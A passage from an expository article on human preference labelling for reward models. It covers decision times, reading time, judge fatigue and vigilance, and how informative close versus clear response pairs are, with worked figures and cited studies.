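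On simulated data, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The benefit was smallest when the simulated times came from a drift-diffusion model, where accuracy with all the data rose only from 76.3% to 77.7%. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times at random, accuracy fell to 67.2%, so using misleading times can be worse than using none.

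On MultiPref, response time "performs poorly" as a sign of how strong a preference is, even though Kaufmann and colleagues compared only judgments by the same person on texts of similar length. Agreement among the four judges was more useful, improving the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a public test, by 3 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. The judges' own labels of "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could be chance. The researchers suspect that the decision time is hard to isolate in MultiPref because judges also had to rate the strength of the preference, compare the responses on three separate qualities, and justify their answers.

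Decision times may be a poor guide to how close a pair is, even without these extra steps. In the drift-diffusion model, they vary so much that a judge with a bound of 1.5 decides a clear pair (drift 1) faster than a very close one (drift 0.1) only 66% of the time. If one pair is two JNDs apart and the other is one, the judge decides the clearer pair faster only 57% of the time. For MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons two at a time, so their method depended on this kind of ordering.

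Repeated choices are far more informative than decision times. Distinguishing a pair that is one JND apart from an equal pair takes about 31 choices but about 600 decision times, even if the judge's usual time for equal pairs is known exactly. Decision times are attractive because most pairs receive only one judgment, and a single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is.

### Reading takes longer than deciding

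People need time to read, click and fill in forms as well as to decide. *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* notes that this extra time can differ between people. It is short when people compare lifted weights, but it is probably most of the total time when they compare AI responses.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people read during a comparison by blurring the text and having participants uncover it with the mouse. Each of the 300 participants compared ten pairs of responses. A prompt and its two responses totaled 356 words on average, ranging from 52 to 825. At 240 words a minute, reading everything once takes a minute and a half on average, but anywhere from 13 seconds to nearly three and a half minutes. If a judge then needs ten seconds to decide an equal pair, under the model they need about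 six for a clear one (drift 1). That four-second difference is easy to miss, since one standard deviation in text length changes the reading time by 56 seconds.

Leaving reading time in the data also distorts the estimates. If the judge with a drift of 0.5 and a bound of 1.5 spent 10 units of time reading in every comparison, the ratio method would give a drift of 0.2 and a bound of 3.75. The judge would seem much more cautious, and the responses much more similar, than they are.

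Adjusting for length helps only partly, because length can also be the reason for the choice. If one response is far too long, the judge may spend a long time on the pair and still have a strong preference. Overall quality also affects decision time. Shevlin et al. and Pirrone et al. both found that people decide faster when both options are good.

De Langis and colleagues found that judges agreed less when reading time per word was longer. The drift-diffusion model would predict this if the slower pairs were closer. But firm differences in taste also lower agreement, and a confusing text is slow to read even when the two responses are very different.

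People re-read responses in 54% of comparisons, and re-reading was associated with higher agreement. They returned to the response they chose in 38% of comparisons and to the one they rejected in 25%, so some of them may have been confirming a decision rather than hesitating. Re-reading was unrelated to how similar the responses were in meaning, but that doesn't show whether people re-read more when the responses are close in quality.

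De Langis and colleagues also found that people tended to skip the later parts of responses. A short reading time can therefore mean that one response was plainly better or that the judge gave up early. Eye tracking could help distinguish the two. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded eye and mouse positions about ten times a second while people questioned AI models and judged the answers. However, the study asked participants to spend at least 90 seconds on this step, so the total time would reveal little about quick decisions.

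### Three kinds of tiredness

A tired judge may form noisier impressions, settle for less evidence, or stop paying attention in some comparisons. Settling for less evidence means lower bounds, which make choices faster but less accurate. The table compares these changes for a clear pair with a gap of σ_d and a close pair with a gap of 0.2σ_d, where σ_d is the comparison noise before the judge tires.

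| Judge's condition | Clear pair: better response chosen | Close pair: better response chosen | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 84% | 58% | Normal |
| 25% more noise | 79% | 56% | Slightly longer |
| Bounds 20% lower | 79% | 56% | About a third shorter |
| Lapses in 10% of comparisons | 81% | 57% | Depends on the lapse |

The noisier judge and the hastier judge make the same number of errors, but their decision times differ. (In the drift-diffusion model, 25% more noise relative to the gap is equivalent to a 20% lower drift with the same bounds.) Asking a hasty judge to slow down might help, while a judge who can no longer see the difference probably needs a break.

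Fatigue reduces accuracy most on clear pairs, because judges are already near chance on close ones and have little accuracy to lose. Detecting the 25% increase in noise with 80% power takes about 830 comparisons of clear pairs early in the session and another 830 late in the session. With close pairs, it takes about 15,600 each time. A dataset of close pairs can therefore show no clear sign of fatigue even when the judges were tired.

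The small loss on close pairs still matters when pooling votes. With 25% more noise, the number of votes needed to detect a small gap rises by about 56%, from about 310 to 485 for the close pair in the table. If judges instead lapse in 10% of comparisons, the number rises by 23%.

Lapse rates seem to vary widely between studies. De Langis and colleagues discarded 1.9% of their trials because the participant had uncovered less than a tenth of the words, perhaps after clicking ahead by accident. This figure includes only the most obvious lapses, and each session had only ten pairs. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of their 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

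Measuring one judge's lapse rate takes many obvious pairs. If a judge gets 5 of 100 wrong, the best estimate of their lapse rate is 10%, since a judge who lapses and picks at random is still right half the time. But the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 23%. Finding out whether the rate rose during an afternoon would take far more obvious pairs than most projects could include.

### Tired observers

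During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they kept watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years of research.

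An observer who reports fewer signals may have become less able to see them or more reluctant to report them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the detection rate falls in both cases. False alarms help to distinguish the two, because a more reluctant observer also raises fewer false alarms. But many vigilance tasks are so easy that people hardly ever raise a false alarm, which leaves little room for a decline.

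*The vigilance decrement*, a review, describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that got around this problem. Participants had to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, the other words included lures, creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to only the four-legged creatures and the lures, they found that participants had become more reluctant to respond but no less able to tell the words apart. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that some researchers therefore think much of the decrement reflects motivation and effort.

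A judge of AI responses could become similarly reluctant and call more ties. Suppose the indifference threshold (τ) doubles from 0.3σ_d to 0.6σ_d while the noise stays the same. On a pair with a gap of 0.5σ_d, ties rise from 21% to 40%. The better response's share of decisive votes also rises, from 73% to 77%, because the judge no longer picks a winner in the most doubtful comparisons. The tired judge would therefore appear to have improved if the ties were discarded.

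Radar operators mostly wait for something to happen, whereas a judge has to make a choice about every pair. Memory may matter too. According to *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018), theories of vigilance have to explain why the decline in performance over time differs between tasks that require memory and tasks that show everything at once. Even when two long responses are on the screen together, a judge can read only one at a time and has to remember the other.

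### Falling agreement in long labelling projects

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, or chose one of two further options for unclear cases. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

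The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot, but longer runs could partly reflect a different mix of tweets. Even with attentive labelling, tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 on average given the overall mix of labels, and about 1.85 in a batch that was 60% negative, 30% neutral and 10% positive.

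Haste doesn't explain the decline in agreement well. The students' typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. They also took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

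Agreement depended much more on whether the students labelled a tweet at about the same time. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time shared a context and had similar energy levels. They may also have sat together and talked, although the procedure required independent work. If so, the early agreement was inflated, and some of the later decline came from working apart. The last batch took a month and ran into the end-of-semester period, so its low agreement doesn't measure tiredness from hours of continuous work.

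Runs of the same answer would be a clearer sign of inattention in comparisons than in sentiment labelling. If the two responses appear in random positions, an attentive judge without a position bias should average two comparisons per run of "left" or "right", however much the responses differ in quality. A judge who picks the left response 70% of the time would average about 2.4.

One paper, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025), does report an hourly decline for comparisons of AI responses. Fifteen professional annotators worked in three groups of five. One group made binary choices, one used a five-point scale, and one used sliders to express support for and opposition to each response.

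| Method | Seconds per example | Reported difficulty (1 to 10) | Quality decline per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | 45.2 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
| Five-point scale | 52.8 | 7.2 | 0.06 |
| Sliders | 38.1 | 5.4 | 0.03 |

These figures are weak evidence. With five people in each group, one unusually tired or careless person could account for much of a difference. Du gives no error bars for the decline and doesn't say what "quality" measures in this comparison. If it runs from 0 to 1, a steady loss of 0.08 an hour would remove 0.64 in an eight-hour day, nearly as much as the binary group's average agreement of 0.67.

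Fatigue would be a more serious problem if it pushed judges in the same direction, for example towards shorter responses, because collecting more votes wouldn't cancel a shared error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit datasets for such shared changes in judges' states. It also describes, as a risk to investigate, that their effects could persist through the reward model into later training.

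### Do close pairs cause the tiredness?

Even if tired judges make more errors, close pairs may not be what tired them. Theories of discrimination predict that a judge will often be wrong about a close pair, but they don't predict that judging it will affect the next comparison. The standard drift-diffusion analysis assumes that repeated choices are independent and ignores their order.

Close pairs add little time to a judge's working day. If a judge reads each pair for 90 seconds, then takes ten seconds to decide an equal pair or six to decide a clear one, a hundred equal pairs take only about seven minutes longer than a hundred clear ones. If close pairs are more tiring, the effort they require or the discouragement of making choices that feel arbitrary is a more likely reason than the extra time.

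Theories of vigilance don't settle whether close comparisons tire the judge more. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes resource-depletion theories, in which demanding tasks use up a limited capacity. On this view, close pairs should be more tiring. If motivation matters more, a long series of obvious comparisons could do as much harm by boring the judge.

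Du claims that subtle differences cause fatigue, but the experiment compared ways of recording an answer and didn't vary the quality gap between responses. The results also don't consistently link difficulty to fatigue. People using the five-point scale found the work harder than those making binary choices and took longer over each example, yet the quality of their judgments declined more slowly.

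An experiment could settle whether close comparisons are more tiring by randomly giving some judges an hour of close pairs and others an hour of clear ones, with texts of the same length. Both groups would then compare the same clear pairs with known answers. If close pairs are more tiring, the judges who had just compared them should make more errors, and their decision times would help show whether their judgments had become noisier or hastier. With about 830 independent test comparisons per group, the study could detect a fall in accuracy from 84% to 79%. In practice it would need more, because comparisons by the same judge aren't independent.

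## Are close pairs worth labelling?

Labels are least reliable on close pairs, because a judge choosing between two equally good responses is effectively guessing. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a single choice carries the most information about the difference between two scores when that difference is zero. A label can therefore be a poor guide to which response is better and still help train a reward model. How much it helps depends largely on how dissimilar the two responses are.

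### The information in one choice

Fisher information measures how much an observation helps estimate an unknown quantity. If one response wins with probability p, each choice has a Fisher information of p(1 − p) about the score difference. After n choices, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

| Quality gap | Better response chosen | Information per choice | Standard error after 100 choices | Information per unit of decision time, relative to an equal pair |
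|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 1 JND | 75% | 0.19 | 0.23 | 82% |
| 2 JND | 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 49% |
| 4 JND | 98.8% | 0.01 | 0.91 | 11% |

Labels on clear pairs tell us little about the size of the gap, because the better response wins nearly every time, whether it leads by four just-noticeable differences (JNDs) or five. Raising one response's score by 0.1 adds 2.5 expected wins per 100 choices when the gap is zero, but only 0.12 when the gap is four JNDs.

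We can estimate the difference between two responses precisely and still not know which is better. If the true difference is 0.1 points, a standard error of 0.2 is too large to tell. If it is 4.4 points (four JNDs), the estimate can be off by a whole point and the better response will still be clear. This is why close pairs need so many votes even though each vote is informative.

Close pairs also take longer to decide, which might cancel their advantage. In the drift-diffusion model the score difference is 2av, where a is the bound and v the drift. Dividing p(1 − p) by the mean decision time gives

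information per unit of time = (1/4a²) · 2av / sinh(2av),

which is also largest at a gap of zero. As the last column of the table shows, time narrows the advantage of close pairs but doesn't reverse it. Reading time makes decision time matter even less. If a judge reads for 90 seconds and needs ten more to decide an equal pair, a pair two JNDs apart takes about 97 seconds in total and carries 36% as much information.

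### Ranking school essays

Schools already use this principle to grade work. In comparative judgement, teachers pick the better of two essays instead of marking each one, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. The adaptive version pairs essays whose current scores are similar. In one trial, 54 judges compared the writing of 1,000 primary school pupils, and the reliability reached 0.96 after 16 judgments of each piece. Reliability is the estimated share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, so 0.96 means that the real differences are typically about five times as large as the errors.

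That figure may be too high. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by the assessment researcher Tom Bramley that adaptive pairing artificially inflates reliability. This could happen, for example, if all the essays were equally good and every judgment were a coin toss. An essay that won its first few comparisons would then meet other recent winners. If it happened to beat them too, the model would place it far above the rest, and the usual reliability formula would count some of this spread as real differences in quality.

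Comparing the rankings from two separate groups of judges is a safer check. According to Jayasinghe and colleagues, reviews of 26 and 101 datasets found that the usual reliability figure agrees well with such checks, and that about ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. But Bramley's objection applies only where earlier results determined the later pairs, so this general agreement doesn't resolve it.

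In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes gave the most accurate rankings when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise level, choosing the pairs expected to separate the essays' scores most clearly worked better. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the judgements with random ones made little difference to the ranking. Random judgements at this rate cut the information from an equal pair by about half (0.7² = 0.49), so the simulations probably included more comparisons than the ranking needed.

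Close pairs work well for ranking essays because each essay has its own score. A choice between two similar essays gives as much information about their score difference as a choice between two dissimilar ones. Unlike such a ranking, a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared.

### What a reward model learns from a close pair

To score new responses, a reward model learns how much weight to give each feature of a response. In a linear model, the probability that a judge prefers the first response is

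P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)),

where θ is the list of weights and x lists the differences between the two responses' features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the standard result that one choice carries information

p(1 − p)xxᵀ

about the weights. The matrix xxᵀ records which combination of weights the choice helps to estimate. The amount of information about that combination is p(1 − p) times the squared length of x, so it depends on how different the responses are as well as how close the choice is.

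Suppose the only features are accuracy and brevity, and each point of either adds one point of score.

| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in brevity | Score difference | First response chosen | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| Equal but dissimilar | 2 | −2 | 0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Better on both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.21 |
| Far better on both | 4 | 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.01 |

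The equal but dissimilar pair is about 200 times as informative as the near-identical one, although both are close. After 200 choices, the standard error of the score difference is about 0.14 for either pair. For the dissimilar pair, the score difference is twice the difference between the two weights, so the difference between the weights has a standard error of 0.07. For the near-identical pair, the score difference is a fifth of the weight on accuracy, so that weight has a standard error of 0.7, and the developer could hardly tell whether judges care about accuracy at all.

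The lower noise of near-identical pairs hardly makes up for this. Even the largest multiplier in Bakshi and colleagues' main analysis, 1.37, would not double the information. A pair that is identical except for a wrong date in one answer can be an exception, if the model's features represent the error as a large difference in accuracy.

Equal pairs can't show how strongly judges care about quality overall, however dissimilar the responses are. An even split on the second pair in the table shows that accuracy and brevity have equal weight, but not how large that weight is. Weights of 5 and 5 would produce an even split, and so would −1 and −1, even though negative weights would mean that judges prefer inaccurate, long-winded answers. To learn how strongly judges care, a developer needs pairs in which one response is better, ideally one that wins about 92% of the time, a gap of 2.2 JNDs.

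Shen and colleagues therefore use both parts of the formula to choose pairs. They favour sets of pairs that have uncertain outcomes and together cover many different feature differences. They compared eight selection methods, using three language models and two datasets from Anthropic. With the same number of labels, their method produced better reward models than choosing the pairs closest to 50% or those with the largest predicted gaps. But another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when human labellers make mistakes.

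*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) shows how choosing prompts at random can mislead a reward model. In its example, the better response to each prompt is always better by the same amount. For nearly all the prompts, the two responses differ in only one feature. For one rare prompt, the better response is worse on that feature but makes up for it on another. A developer who samples at random will probably miss the rare prompt, and the reward model can then rank its two responses the wrong way round. Reliable labels don't prevent this mistake, since nearly all the labels in the example are correct.

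Das and colleagues instead chose pairs whose feature differences the earlier pairs had covered least. They tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small, old language model. A reward model trained on 5% of the available pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. That would cut the labelling cost by seven eighths, although the labels came from a sentiment classifier rather than people. The version they tested left out p(1 − p), so its success is evidence for choosing dissimilar responses rather than close ones.

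### Errors that the formula leaves out

The information formula assumes that judges' choices reflect quality plus random noise, so it leaves out lapses, in which a judge picks without regard to quality. Lapses strengthen the case for close pairs. If judges choose at random 10% of the time, and the model allows for this, the information from a pair falls by 19% when the responses are equal, 39% when they are two JNDs apart and 83% when they are four apart. The loss grows with the gap because a rare vote for the worse response could be either a real preference or a lapse. An ordinary reward model doesn't allow for lapses. If it scores one response four JNDs ahead and a judge picks the other by accident, the training penalty is 4.4, compared with 0.69 for either choice on an equal pair.

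Biases do more harm on close pairs. Suppose judges can't decide when the perceived difference is below 0.3σ_d, where σ_d is the comparison noise, and pick the longer response in those cases. The longer of two equally good responses then wins 62% of the time, and a reward model learns to score it about half a point higher. These labels are still highly informative according to the formula, because it measures how fast the model learns judges' choices, regardless of whether those choices are good.

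An overlooked flaw can also make a clear pair look close. If judges notice a fatal error in a proof 30% of the time and otherwise guess, the sound proof wins 65% of comparisons, and by the formula each choice is 91% as informative as a choice between equal responses. But the reward model learns to score the flawed proof only 0.62 points lower than the sound one. If 80% of the judges who miss the error prefer the flawed proof, the model learns to score the flawed proof 0.24 points higher.

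### What a wrong choice costs

Sometimes the pair itself matters, for instance when a developer needs to pick one of two responses to publish. The expected loss from relying on a single judgment is the quality gap (Δ) times the probability of choosing the worse response:

expected loss = Δ · Φ(−Δ / σ_d).

| Quality gap | One judge is right | Expected loss, one judge | Expected loss, majority of three |
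|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25σ_d | 60% | 0.10σ_d | 0.09σ_d |
| 0.75σ_d | 77% | 0.17σ_d | 0.10σ_d |
| σ_d | 84% | 0.16σ_d | 0.07σ_d |
| 2σ_d | 98% | 0.05σ_d | 0.003σ_d |

The loss is greatest at a gap of about 0.75σ_d, or 1.1 JNDs, where mistakes are common and the gap is large enough for them to matter. The loss is zero for equal responses, since either choice is fine. Adding two more judges helps most at slightly larger gaps, around 1.15σ_d, and hardly at all on very close pairs.

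Luo and colleagues study a similar quantity, regret, which is the quality lost when a reward model doesn't pick the best response. They prove that regret can fall faster when the best response is usually clearly better than the others, because small scoring errors then seldom change which response scores highest. If the average squared error in the scores falls to a thousandth, the upper limit on regret falls to about a thousandth in the clearest case, but only to a tenth if many of the choices may be close. This result is about the choices a reward model will face in use, so it doesn't imply that developers should train it only on clear pairs.

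Luo and colleagues' simulation shows that noisy labels do harm, but not that close responses make bad training data. They altered between 10% and 80% of the training pairs, redrawing each one's win probability at random from between 40% and 60%. Regret rose as they altered more pairs. But they left the true quality gaps unchanged, so the simulated judges were nearly guessing even on pairs where one response was much better.

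### Training without close pairs

The strongest evidence against using close pairs comes from Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on a public dataset of human choices, used it to estimate the preference gap between the two responses in each pair, and trained a second reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. They then used the second model to train a language model, and GPT-4 compared the language model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. The table gives the share of comparisons that the language model won.

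| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best results came from keeping 40% to 60% of the pairs. Lin and colleagues picked the best of several subset sizes after seeing the results, which makes the filtered data look somewhat better than it is. But the random subsets had the same advantage and still did worse.

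The filtered reward models were no better at predicting which response people preferred. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they assigned to the preferred response, did rise. Training on pairs with large gaps should raise this figure, because it teaches the model to give larger score differences. Larger differences also have a stronger effect on the language model in later training, which could explain some of the improvement in its answers.

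The pairs that Lin and colleagues removed may also have had worse problems than being close. When they trained a reward model only on pairs with small gaps, its accuracy fell below 50%. Training on random labels should give about 50%, so many of these labels may have been wrong or have reflected conflicting standards. Removing these pairs could help even if correctly labelled close pairs are useful. The method doesn't reduce labelling costs, because the filter uses a reward model already trained on all the labels.

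Some datasets leave out close pairs simply because a Bradley-Terry model with binary labels can't represent a tie. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2-Preference excludes pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart in quality for this reason. This discards responses that differ but are equally good, along with near-identical ones. A developer could keep these pairs by counting each tie as half a win for each response.

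In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of errors in labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, for example whether A beats B by more than C beats D. They flipped these labels at random, most often when the two preferences were about equally strong, and performance stayed the same or improved slightly. At the highest noise level, a label was right only 56% of the time even when one preference was stronger by 4 points. The flips changed which preference was marked as stronger, not which response was marked as better, so the experiment doesn't show that wrong choices between close responses are harmless.

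Chittepu and colleagues also compared two ways of building the training data. One represented every preference equally, and the other included strong preferences more often.

| Training data | Accuracy on new pairs | Win rate of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every preference equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Strong preferences more often | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The win rates are against a model trained by a standard method, with a larger reward model as the judge. Including more weak preferences made the model better at predicting which response scored higher, but its own answers were worse. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the model fitted noisy weak preferences and so fitted strong ones less well.

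Accuracy can be misleading because it counts every pair equally, whatever the gap in quality between the two responses. If a reward model corrects ten mistakes on pairs with a gap of 0.2 points and makes one new mistake on a pair with a gap of 3, its accuracy improves, but it gains 2 points of quality on the close pairs and loses 3 on the clear one.
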